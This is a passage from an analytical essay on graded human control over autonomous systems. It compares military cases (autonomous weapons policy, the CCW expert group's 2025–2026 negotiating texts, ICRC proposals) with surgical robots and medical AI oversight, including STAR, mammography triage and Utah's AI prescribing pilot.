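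One set of minimums can't suit every weapon either. Phalanx would score badly on time, although waiting for approval could get the crew killed. Nayak and colleagues face the same difficulty with cyber defences that are useful because they are fast, and suggest that these may need a separate threshold. A sensible scoring system would set different minimums for different kinds of target and place, much as bridge rules do. At sea, a low minimum for time would need to come with strict minimums for prediction and for keeping other aircraft out of the way.

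### When users judge their own case

Critics object that the people who assess a weapon are often the people who want to use it. Under the US directive, the same department develops a weapon, reviews it and can waive the review. Amoroso and Tamburrini make the related complaint that criteria for national reviews differ between countries, and that a weapon that fails today may pass later because a government has changed its policy.

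One proposal is to require states to notify each other of proposed exceptions and justify them. External checks within a country can also help. AGORA lists an American law, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, on notification of waivers under the directive. Notification makes waivers harder to hide but doesn't prevent them. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate panel has also approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

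Armed forces don't always choose the least human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount that an earlier version of the Brimstone missile, which could only find targets by itself, was incompatible with Britain's rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser. This is evidence against the suspicion that armies will always judge how much control is needed in the way that suits them, but it is only one case, and Britain wasn't fighting for its survival.

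In the earlier model of rules and case-by-case judgement, a graded policy helps only if it reduces the share of cases that commanders wrongly delegate. Publishing the levels in advance should do that, because a commander who is eager to delegate can't easily claim that a town is a desert. The same commander would have much more discretion in interpreting the word "appropriate".

### When the situation changes

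A grade can also become wrong after launch. A newer Harpy can search for up to nine hours, long enough for the enemy to park a mobile radar beside a school. Suppose civilians enter an area at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that some will arrive during a mission of *h* hours is 1 − e<sup>−*h*/10</sup>, or about 2% for ten minutes, 10% for one hour and 59% for nine hours. Even if an officer correctly judged the area empty before launch, civilians would probably have entered it by the end of a nine-hour mission.

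One response is to make the permission expire. The US directive requires a weapon to stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish within the intended area and time. But civilians may enter the area before the time is up, so an operator at level 3 should also have to check the current situation before approving each attack. That check can't affect a weapon without a communications link, so an army should choose the level of control for the most dangerous place such a weapon could reach, including the town beyond the trench if its navigation might fail.

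### When grades drift

Officials may also lower the required level of control a little at a time, as critics predict, though the example here is only one change. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the 2012 directive as accepting supervised autonomous defence for bases and vehicles with people in them. The 2023 exemptions also cover the defence of uncrewed vehicles, even when the attack isn't sudden or massed. The original reasons for an exception, a crew in danger and too little time to decide, no longer have to apply. The attacking equipment can have people inside, so a machine might kill a boat's crew to save an empty drone.

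The Lieber Institute essay gives Gaza as a more serious example, arguing that flexible human judgement can become nominal approval when software proposes too many targets. The reports about Lavender are disputed, so this example is weaker evidence than the text of the directive. But the mechanism is plausible, because the official grade can stay at level 3 while the time spent on each target falls from half an hour to twenty seconds.

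The Pentagon is also under pressure to move faster. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval process for buying and fielding weapons that destroy drones. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported deadlines for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Buying weapons faster doesn't necessarily reduce human control over them, but it leaves less time to discover that a weapon needs more control.

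An annual review could tighten the grades, for instance after an accident, as well as loosen them. To make tightening more likely, a government could let each exception lapse after a few years unless its supporters can produce records of how often the weapon chose wrong targets and how often operators stopped it. Those records should also include how long operators had for each decision, so that a fall from half an hour to twenty seconds would count as a change of grade.

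## Human control in surgery and medical decisions

Hospitals can keep records like these more easily than armies can, because they know which patients a machine treated and usually find out how those patients fared. This makes medicine a good place to see how graded control works in practice. In surgery, many writers use the scale that Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed in *Medical robotics* (2017).

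### Six levels of surgical autonomy

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's movements, often on a smaller scale | Makes every movement | da Vinci, for operations through small incisions |
| 1 | Steers or restricts the instrument | Controls it continuously | RIO, which resists cuts outside the planned area of bone |
| 2 | Carries out a particular task | Sets the task, watches and steps in if needed | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
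| 3 | Draws up a plan and carries it out | Chooses or approves the plan | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions during an operation | Supervises, as with a junior surgeon | No cleared device |
| 5 | Performs a whole operation | Nothing | None |

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, classified 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. Level 1 is the lowest on their scale, so it includes robots that only copy the surgeon's hand movements. Only 19 of the 49 came with clinical test data. Most makers had to show only that their robot was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

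The FDA has since cleared at least one more robot that does part of the work itself, Monogram's knee-replacement system. It received clearance in March 2025, according to Zimmer Biomet (2025), which bought Monogram. In August 2026, Shahid, Fatima and colleagues still knew of no level 4 or 5 device in clinical use (*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, 2026).

Experts assign some surgical robots to different levels of autonomy. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) puts ROBODOC, which mills bone for hip implants, at level 2. Lee and colleagues put its successor, TSolution One, at level 3, and *Surgery 4.0* describes robotic bone milling as level 4. In each case a surgeon approves a plan and watches the robot cut. A hospital rule for "level 3 robots" would therefore be ambiguous unless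 it also listed what the surgeon must do.

### Duties that depend on the task, the tissue and the robot

Ficuciello and colleagues vary the surgeon's duties according to what the robot does, where in the body it works and how it does the task. Tamburrini and Amoroso use the same three factors for weapons.

At level 0 the surgeon controls everything and only has to check that the robot's scaled-down movements match the intended ones. A level 1 robot can resist the surgeon's hand, for instance by stiffening when an instrument nears an artery. The surgeon then needs the power to override it, and enough time and information to decide whether to do so. If the robot used machine learning to identify the areas the instruments must avoid, the surgeon should check it more often than if a person had marked them.

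At level 2, the surgeon chooses a task and supervises without touching the controls. How closely they must watch depends on the tissue. Bone keeps its shape, so ROBODOC can rely on measurements from a scan. But bowel moves with breathing and blood flow, so a surgeon supervising STAR, the bowel-sewing robot, has to check more often and judge whether the robot has adjusted correctly. At level 3, the surgeon must understand why the robot proposes each plan, compare the plans and choose in time. If the robot learned its strategy from data, it may need to explain its plans to the surgeon.

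Suppose a hospital could use STAR to rejoin a patient's bowel after a surgeon has removed a diseased piece. The table applies the scheme to this operation, using details from *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the STAR study.

| Stage | Level | What makes supervision harder | Surgeon's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the diseased piece | 0 | Nothing, since the surgeon does it | Operate |
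| Plan the stitches | 3 | The bowel may shift after the robot maps it | Choose between even spacing and extra corner stitches, knowing why corners leak |
| Wait for a pause in breathing | 2 | The robot uses a learned detector, which was right in 90% of 60 samples from live pigs | Check that the bowel is still |
| Sew | 2 | The bowel changes shape, and corners are hard to reach | Check every stitch, and the corners most carefully |
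| Deal with unexpected bleeding | 0 | The surgeon has to take over quickly | Stop the robot and operate |

The scheme explains why some stages need more attention but not how much is enough, which experiments can help determine. STAR needed help with about a third of its stitches in live pigs, so a surgeon who checked only every third stitch would probably have missed most of the errors. If a later version needed one adjustment in a thousand stitches, a hospital could reasonably ask for less checking.

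Ficuciello and colleagues also identify a problem that better robots may not solve. Few surgeons can sew together blood vessels a millimetre wide, and a robot could let others offer the operation. But if only those few surgeons can tell when the robot is going wrong, hospitals without one of them still can't use it safely. The possible loss of skill among colonoscopists suggests that even experts may become worse supervisors if they stop operating.

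### What happened in the experiments

Saeidi and colleagues compared STAR with surgeons at joining synthetic bowel. STAR sewed five joins, while surgeons sewed four with hand-held instruments and four with da Vinci. STAR needed 0.17 corrections per stitch, compared with 1.03 for hand-held instruments and 0.44 for da Vinci, and it spaced its stitches more evenly. It took 55 minutes on average, about as long as surgeons with hand-held instruments but longer than the 32 minutes with da Vinci.

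The surgeons made their own corrections, while STAR relied on its operator for them. The comparison therefore shows that STAR and a supervisor together can sew more consistently than a surgeon alone, but not that STAR could do so unsupervised. In the live pigs, STAR took 62 minutes on average, including about 10 minutes of supervision, while a surgeon who operated on one other pig for comparison took 26 minutes.

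A surgical robot may need more human help with some stitches than with others. *Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery* (2022) describes an earlier test in which the robot STAR and a surgeon divided the stitching according to the robot's confidence. STAR alone placed 94.7% of stitches accurately. With human intervention a quarter of the time, accuracy rose to 98.1%, which cut the error rate by nearly two-thirds.

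Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, tested a robot on eight pig gallbladders that it had not encountered before, and it needed no human intervention. One part of its software processes the video and produces an instruction in words, either the next task or a correction. Another part turns the instruction into movements. The robot corrected its own mistakes about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science.

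SRT-H performed only one phase of a gallbladder removal, in which surgeons clip and cut the duct and artery. *ImitateCholec*, a dataset for training such robots, divides this phase into 17 tasks. SRT-H also operated on organs outside the body, which didn't bleed or move with breathing.

Researchers have since moved on to live animals. In December 2025 the Toumai robot, made by Shanghai MicroPort MedBot, clamped and cut a live pig's bile duct, according to Firstpost. Quast's *No Hands on Deck* describes ARISE, a robot that succeeded in every injection under the retina or into retinal veins, both in pig eyes and in live animals. Its positioning errors were about 80% smaller than those of people injecting by hand. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026) automated a less dangerous task, but for whole operations. Their robot moved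 the camera while surgeons removed kidneys from live pigs, and gave a steadier view than a human assistant.

*Unleashing the Potential* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of a robot in Shanghai to repair bulging aortas in four patients. Surgeons calculated from scans how far and how fast each wire and stent should move. The robot carried out one step at a time and would halt if it met more than 2 newtons of resistance, to avoid piercing a vessel. It could have moved between steps by itself, but the researchers made it wait for a surgeon to press "confirm" each time, for ethical and safety reasons. In India, Monogram completed what it called the first fully autonomous saw-based knee replacement on a patient in July 2025, as part of a trial of 102 operations, according to MedTech Dive.

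| Robot and test | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| STAR on synthetic bowel | Placed 118 stitches | Chose plans and made 20 corrections |
| STAR in four live pigs | Placed 86 stitches | Approved each firing of the needle and adjusted 29 stitches |
| SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders | Completed all eight | Did not intervene |
| Toumai in a live pig | Got 88% of steps right first time and corrected the rest | Left nearly the whole procedure to the robot |
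| Aortic robot in four patients | Completed all four repairs without major complications | Confirmed every step and did some of the work manually |

People did the most in the operations on patients, although nothing went seriously wrong in them. That is sensible, because researchers can learn little about rare failures from a few successes. If a robot fails in a share *p* of operations, its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A robot that fails in 31% of operations would have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence, researchers would need 299 successes in a row.

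### Fewer readers, then fewer reviews

The numbers are much larger in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

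Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, without causing more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed, were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings, according to ecancer's 2026 report on the trial. For 1,000 women, that means about 1,120 readings instead of 2,000, so roughly one scan in eight had a second reader.

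This is strong evidence that hospitals can use an AI score to choose which scans are worth having a second radiologist read. It doesn't show that low-risk scans need no radiologist, because a radiologist still read every scan. The trial also can't separate the benefit of sorting the scans from the benefit of marking suspicious areas. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm, and finding those would have exposed women to treatment they didn't need.

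A pilot in Utah reduces human review further. Since October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review the AI's decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, when they begin checking only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

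The short list provides much of the protection here. A patient who reacts badly to a cream can usually stop using it, so a review the next day may still prevent most of the harm. But 100 patients are too few to reveal every danger. If one patient in 200 has a condition that makes a common acne cream unsafe, the chance that nobody among the first 100 patients has it is about 61%. Among 500 patients, the chance is still 8%. Physicians could approve every prescription in the first stage, find nothing wrong and still not know how the AI handles such a patient.

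A larger first stage would help, as would testing the AI on invented patients with rare conditions. The number of patients treated is also a weak reason to loosen review unless the AI's decisions were good. A state could set a maximum error rate for moving to the next stage, and require approval in advance again if errors in the weekly sample exceeded that rate.

### When waiting harms the patient

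In most operations, a surgeon who is unsure can pause the robot, but a pause is dangerous if the patient is bleeding heavily or a clot is blocking blood flow to the brain. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that robots might eventually act without approval in a few such emergencies, for example to stabilise a patient with a ruptured aneurysm. They call this "restricted unconditional autonomy" and place it between levels 3 and 4, because the robot would plan and perform one limited task rather than a whole operation. A milder alternative is to let the robot begin but give the surgeon a brief chance to veto.

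The case for letting a surgical robot act without approval depends on how long approval takes and how many mistakes it prevents. Suppose each minute of waiting lowers a patient's chance of a good recovery by 0.4 percentage points, and a surgeon's check raises it by 3 points by catching the robot's mistakes. The check is worth waiting for if it takes less than 7.5 minutes. If the nearest qualified surgeon needs ten minutes to connect, starting at once gives the patient a better chance. These numbers are invented, and a hospital would need real ones before letting the robot start without approval. It would also need evidence from emergencies, where the robot may perform differently than in planned operations.

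In *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*, Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini (2024) accept that human control can conflict with the patient's best interests. When it does, the patient's interests should come first if the evidence is good enough, because the main reason for requiring human control in surgery is to protect the patient.

Remote surgery can reduce the conflict by letting a specialist treat the patient sooner. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) discusses strokes caused by clots, which affect more than 690,000 Americans a year. Many rural hospitals can't remove the clot and have to send the patient elsewhere. Instead, local staff could make the opening into the blood vessel, and a robot could do the hardest part, guiding a catheter through the arteries. A distant specialist would approve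 the robot's plan for each subtask and supervise. If the system detected a fault, it would pause, and the local staff would have to know when and how to intervene.

In June 2025 the surgeon Vipul Patel, operating from Florida, removed the prostate of a patient in Angola in about 90 minutes, over a network route of 17,000 km, according to MicroPort (2025). Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip over that distance takes at least 0.17 seconds. A surgeon can work around a short, steady delay, but a broken connection is more serious. If the link fails while the robot is halfway to a clot, it has to continue, hold still or withdraw, and holding still leaves the clot blocking blood flow to the brain.

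Hospitals should therefore decide before the operation how the robot should respond if the link is lost at each step. Holding still may be right while a needle is near an artery, but finishing a nearly complete movement may be safer at another point. A trained doctor beside the patient is still the best safeguard. Where no such doctor is available, the hospital must compare using the robot with sending the patient on a long ambulance journey.

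### Who is liable

At present the surgeon usually makes the final decision and bears much of the responsibility. Lee and colleagues note that cleared robots at levels 2 and 3 limit risk by requiring the surgeon to decide which automatic actions to allow, but they doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous robots. Under Ficuciello and colleagues' scheme, a surgeon who neglected their duties of control may be responsible for harm a robot causes if more careful supervision might have prevented it. A surgeon who did everything the scheme requires can argue that someone else, such as the manufacturer, is responsible.

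That is fair only if the duties are possible to perform. Suppose a robot gives the surgeon half a second to veto a movement, and the movement tears a vessel. The surgeon had the authority to stop it but no real chance to do so. It would be fairer to blame the manufacturer that chose the half-second limit and the hospital that accepted it. If the surgeon was operating remotely, investigators would also ask whether the hospital had trained its local staff to take over.

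Medicine has an advantage over war here because injured patients don't have to prove a crime. They can seek compensation for negligence, which requires no intent to harm, and insurers can share the cost of rare failures. The law is less clear for a level 5 robot, which operates alone. The FDA regulates devices but leaves the practice of medicine to the profession, and such a robot would arguably be both a device and a practitioner. Yang, Cambias and colleagues suggest that the FDA could certify the robot's safety and the medical profession could license it as it licenses human surgeons.

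### How far the comparison with weapons goes

Patients can refuse to have a robot operate on them. Ficuciello and colleagues think that patients should hear how the robot compares with ordinary surgery and what power the surgeon has to stop it. If the surgeon can't answer a question about the machine, an engineer should. The argument from dignity has little force against a robot like STAR, because the patient and the surgeon have both considered whether the robot should do the work. An unconscious stroke patient can't consent, but doctors can reasonably assume that most people would want treatment, whereas nobody can assume that a soldier would agree to be attacked.

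In surgery, the patient who bears the risk also receives the benefit. If a robot causes serious complications in 2% of operations and the available surgeon in 4%, a patient who chooses the robot lowers their own risk without putting anyone else at greater risk. A weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers also saves lives, but the army gains the military advantage while civilians bear the remaining risk. A lower error rate can therefore be almost enough to justify using a surgical robot, but it doesn't settle whether an attack should happen at all.

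Surgeons can expect a robot that did well in last year's trial to do about as well this year if the patients and software are similar. The bowel moves during surgery, but nobody is moving it to fool the camera. In war, an enemy who learns how a weapon recognises vehicles can disguise a tank or set up a decoy, so the weapon's measured error rate may soon be wrong. Medicine has some adversaries too, although most patients will never encounter one. Criminals could attack a hospital's network, and Yang, Cambias and colleagues list cybersecurity among the risks of greater autonomy.

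Doctors can also find out later whether a decision was right. The Swedish researchers compared two ways of reading scans and then waited to see which women developed cancer. An army can't randomly assign real attacks to people and machines, and it may never learn who was in a building it destroyed. Missile defence is closer to medicine in this respect, because a navy can fire repeatedly at practice targets and count the misses. This is another reason an exception for Phalanx is easier to justify than one for a weapon that targets people.

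American medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and the FDA publishes the reports. The system misses many incidents, but it lets outsiders notice patterns. Armed forces usually investigate themselves and decide what to release, as the Pentagon did after the Minab strike. Secrecy about a weapon's weak points can be legitimate during a war, but an independent body could see the full reports and publish the number and type of errors.

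Some medical methods would work for weapons if adapted. As in the Swedish trial, an army could have one officer judge every strike and a second review any that software rated as dangerous to civilians. It would first have to test the ratings against actual civilian harm, since wrong ratings would send the second officer to the wrong strikes. Utah's stages would need the same kind of evidence, because five hundred attacks without a recorded mistake prove little if nobody checked whether civilians were harmed.

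Liang and colleagues' robot halts when it meets unexpected resistance, and a weapon could likewise abort when its sensors disagree or a person appears near the target. Stopping is in some ways easier for a weapon, because it can often do so without hurting anyone, while halting an operation leaves the patient partway through surgery. Armies therefore have less excuse than surgeons for letting a machine continue under uncertainty.

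The emergency exception transfers least well to military decisions. A surgical robot that stops a haemorrhage without approval risks the patient's life to save that same patient. A commander who skips approval because a convoy is about to escape risks other people's lives, and a driver whom the software has mistaken for a soldier gains nothing from the faster decision. Missile defence comes closest to the surgical case because the crew's own lives are at stake, though a mistake could still kill airliner passengers.

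## What states have agreed about control and context

A hospital can write its own rules for a surgical robot, but an army is more likely to accept limits on its weapons if its rivals do too. Governments have looked for shared limits on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, including the 1995 ban on blinding lasers and the older rules on fenced minefields.

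The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if one of them objects. This helps keep the United States, Russia and China in the talks, since nobody can outvote them, but it also lets the least willing government block any sentence. When members could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, supporters of a ban negotiated the 1997 treaty outside the CCW, and none of the three powers joined it.

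According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, members agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised a draft known as the rolling text between rounds of talks.

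### The December 2025 draft

Belgium and many others first asked for "meaningful human control". By 2025 the rolling text instead used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, In den Bosch asked delegates whether this phrase meant people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. If so, the text could allow a Harpy, whose operators choose only a category of target.

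The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), dated 18 December, sets out limits on these weapons in Part III. It was a working draft, circulated on the understanding that no part had consensus until the whole text did.

| Clause | Content | Fixed or variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bans, "in all circumstances", the use of weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, or that nobody could use lawfully | Fixed |
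| 2 | Bans use if people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires | The ban is fixed, but the same weapon may pass in one place and fail in another |
| 3 | Bans attacks on civilians and civilian objects | Fixed |
| 4 | Tells states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Fixed, except for the few a state needs for training and countermeasures |
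| 5 | Allows use only in line with IHL | The duties are fixed, but what they require depends on the attack |
| 6 | Calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Variable |
| 7 | Lists five measures that states "should" take to ensure such control | Variable, and states may add others |
| 8 | Tells states to take all of this into account when they design, develop and use the weapons | Fixed, though "take into account" is loose |

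Only clause 1 contains the words "in all circumstances", and it adds little to existing law, which already forbids such weapons whether or not they are autonomous. Clause 2 is more useful because it applies the general ban on indiscriminate attacks to the main worry about autonomous weapons, which is that users may not know what the weapons will hit.

Most of the practical detail is in the five measures of clause 7:

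- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Those who use the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.
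- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Even before the later compromises, the draft did not require a person to approve each target. A Harpy could probably satisfy all five measures if its operators limited it to a small area and a short time. It carries one warhead, attacks only radars and destroys itself, so under the draft's "and/or" wording its operators would not need any way to recall it.

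### Control and human judgement

By July 2026 the phrase had become "human judgement and control", and the draft made clear that this need not mean constant, direct control. At the group's last session, which began on 31 August, In den Bosch proposed changing it to "control and human judgement". Delegates argued over the change, as recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript that may contain small errors in wording.

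In the older phrase, "human" describes both the judgement and the control, but in the new one it describes only the judgement. Software that turns a drone back at the edge of its map square controls the drone in a sense, but no person is exercising that control then. Britain liked the new order because armed forces also rely on technical and organisational controls, while legal judgement has to stay with people. Israel said the older phrase could suggest continuous human control of the weapon.

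Pakistan objected that the new phrase could imply that a machine might control itself. Sri Lanka feared that if control became purely technical, courts would find it much harder to hold a commander responsible for a war crime. Belgium pointed out that it had already compromised by giving up the phrase "meaningful human control".

The order of the words matters more because the next sentence doesn't say clearly what people must do. In den Bosch proposed that people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the expected effects of the attack that it will be lawful. Pakistan pointed out that, because of the word "provided", a commander might satisfy the whole requirement by deciding in good faith before launch that an attack would be lawful, whatever the weapon did next. Norway agreed that a decision before launch is sometimes enough, but not always, because the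 law also requires attackers to reassess when circumstances change.

Ireland therefore proposed that people must keep the ability to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", and much of the later disagreement was about that phrase.

### Air defence and continuous control

Singapore replied that Ireland's wording was impossible to apply to air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. It added that constant human control contradicts the idea of autonomy. Finland said more broadly that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can stop the attack.

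Singapore is right about fast missiles, as the timings for ship defence show. But a nine-hour patrol gives operators plenty of time to intervene if they have a working link to the weapon. Norway offered a reading of the Irish text that fits both cases. On this reading, people need to be able to act only when the law requires a judgement. A ship's crew would make that judgement when they set the gun to automatic. The operators of a long-range weapon might have to make another during the patrol if civilians move into the area.

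Israel argued that people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it, without supervising it throughout. This responds to Sri Lanka's call for real-time control, but not to Norway or Pakistan, which had both accepted that control need not be constant. Israel also wanted to remove the requirement that people determine whether an attack will be lawful. Its version would accept either kind of control as long as the weapon's use was lawful. The law already requires lawful use, so the sentence would no longer add anything about human judgement.

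Türkiye gave its own interpretation of "control and human judgement" on 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, it said the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said a weapon may act by itself within limits a person has already authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself.

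### What three powers would accept

The United States named three measures that it considers always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. Its wording was stricter in one respect than that of the Chair, who had asked that those responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects. The American delegate said that this ability isn't enough if nobody uses it. The American position is more specific than the "appropriate levels" of judgement in Directive 3000.09.

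The United States would require other measures, including the ability to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, only "to the extent feasible". The law of war already uses feasibility as a standard, and some attacks are too fast to cancel, such as a shot that lands in two seconds. But what is feasible during an attack depends partly on what the army bought years before. If it chose a cheaper drone with no radio link, its officers could truthfully say that calling the drone back was not feasible. A feasibility test protects civilians better if it also applies when an army designs or chooses the weapon.

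China said that human control should be the core of the provision and preferred the older phrase, but it also wanted to weaken several of the measures and keep wide freedom over the form that control takes. It said that calling a chain of command "responsible" was a subjective judgement, and it found the limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive. It proposed building in ways to deactivate or destroy a weapon "as needed".

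Russia set out its position a week after the report's adoption, at a meeting to prepare for the next review of the convention. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate called human control an important way to ensure compliance with the law, but said that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. He also saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions, and said autonomous weapons could bring humanitarian advantages. On this view, an army that approves every target and an army that approves only the launch could both claim to exercise human control, and nobody would have grounds to reject either claim.

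### Whether context makes safeguards optional

Canada gave the fullest defence of letting control depend on context. It said that people have to judge how much control a situation needs and whether to exercise it directly or indirectly, before or during an attack. It therefore read the listed measures as options that states could apply according to their circumstances, not as cumulative obligations.

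Bangladesh warned that the expressions "include inter alia", "can limit" and "taking into account" could make essential safeguards optional. Sri Lanka added that armed forces could cite the operational context to lower the required level of control during a war.

The ICRC offered a better way to combine the two concerns. It told delegates that every measure on the list is necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details will vary. The list leaves room for context because it sets no maximum area or duration. An army might let a weapon search for five minutes over a town and several hours over empty sea, but it would have to set a time limit in both places, and investigators could ask why the officers chose it. Investigators would have much less to ask about if context could excuse an officer from setting any limit at all.

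Delegates also disagreed about whether to limit the number of engagements, meaning how many times a weapon may attack by itself. The December draft included this limit, but In den Bosch's September proposal left it out. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the limit back. Norway said that requiring a new authorisation after a set number of attacks is a practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intent.

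A limit of one attack would come close to Roff and Moyes's demand for a new human order before each attack. It would make no difference to a Harpy, which can attack only once, but it would prevent a drone carrying six small bombs from destroying six lorries when the commander had only one in mind.

### What the experts adopted

On 3 September, In den Bosch circulated a revised report without the clause on making and transferring unlawful weapons. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he dropped it because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Existing law still forbids armies to use such weapons, but the clause was also meant to keep governments from building or selling them.

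The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. When In den Bosch presented it the following week, he said it contained a requirement of control and human judgement, an explanation of how people exercise them, and relevant measures. The main known differences from the December draft are these:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | A "functionally integrated combination" that can identify, select and engage a target | A combination "operating together" that is capable of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" |
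| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Law that control should uphold | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | In den Bosch removed the clause the day before adoption |

The main phrase no longer includes the word "context-appropriate", but the idea is still part of the debate. In den Bosch's September proposals covered context in a separate paragraph, with an instruction to consider the operational setting and the capabilities of the whole weapon. Delegations such as Canada and the United Arab Emirates supported the new wording while insisting that the right kind of control depends on the situation.

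The change in the third row could matter outside war. Norway thought that "international law applicable in armed conflict" would still include human rights law where it applies during a conflict. But the phrase doesn't obviously cover a police force using an autonomous weapon against a crowd in peacetime.

The group settled one old uncertainty about what it means for a weapon to select a target. Just before adoption, In den Bosch recorded an understanding, close to the one in Directive 3000.09, that a weapon counts as autonomous if people choose only a class of targets and the weapon picks the individual object, as the Harpy does.

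Other parts of the definition are less clear. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that components "operating together" may belong to a loose network, in which one sensor finds the target, another confirms it and a third machine fires. The machines that make up the weapon could then change from one attack to the next. Because the definition depends on what components can do, it might include equipment that nobody built as part of a weapon. Lawyers who review new weapons would need to know where such a system begins and ends.

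The report is also not a treaty. Türkiye recorded that it accepts the word "must" only as a reflection of duties each state already has. Austria said the outcome fell well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report leaves out some of the group's progress but is still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. That seems fair. The group agreed on a definition and a list of subjects, which are useful to anyone drafting a treaty, but its members still disagree about how much human control the agreed words require.

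### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC thinks people must control a weapon's effects in each attack, but it doesn't claim that existing law requires direct human control over the weapon itself. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) sets out how a treaty could ensure control over effects by banning the weapons that are hardest to control and limiting the use of all others.

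One ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, much as clause 2 of the December draft did. The other, which would be new, would forbid states to develop or use autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. Besides the danger to fighters who are wounded or surrendering, the ICRC fears that police forces would adopt such weapons and that armed groups would acquire or modify them.

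States could use the remaining weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. They would also have to limit the area, duration and scale of each operation. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it becomes a civilian object again once they get off and it returns to its ordinary route. A weapon launched while the troops were aboard might not detect the change. A tank is far less likely to become civilian before the weapon arrives.

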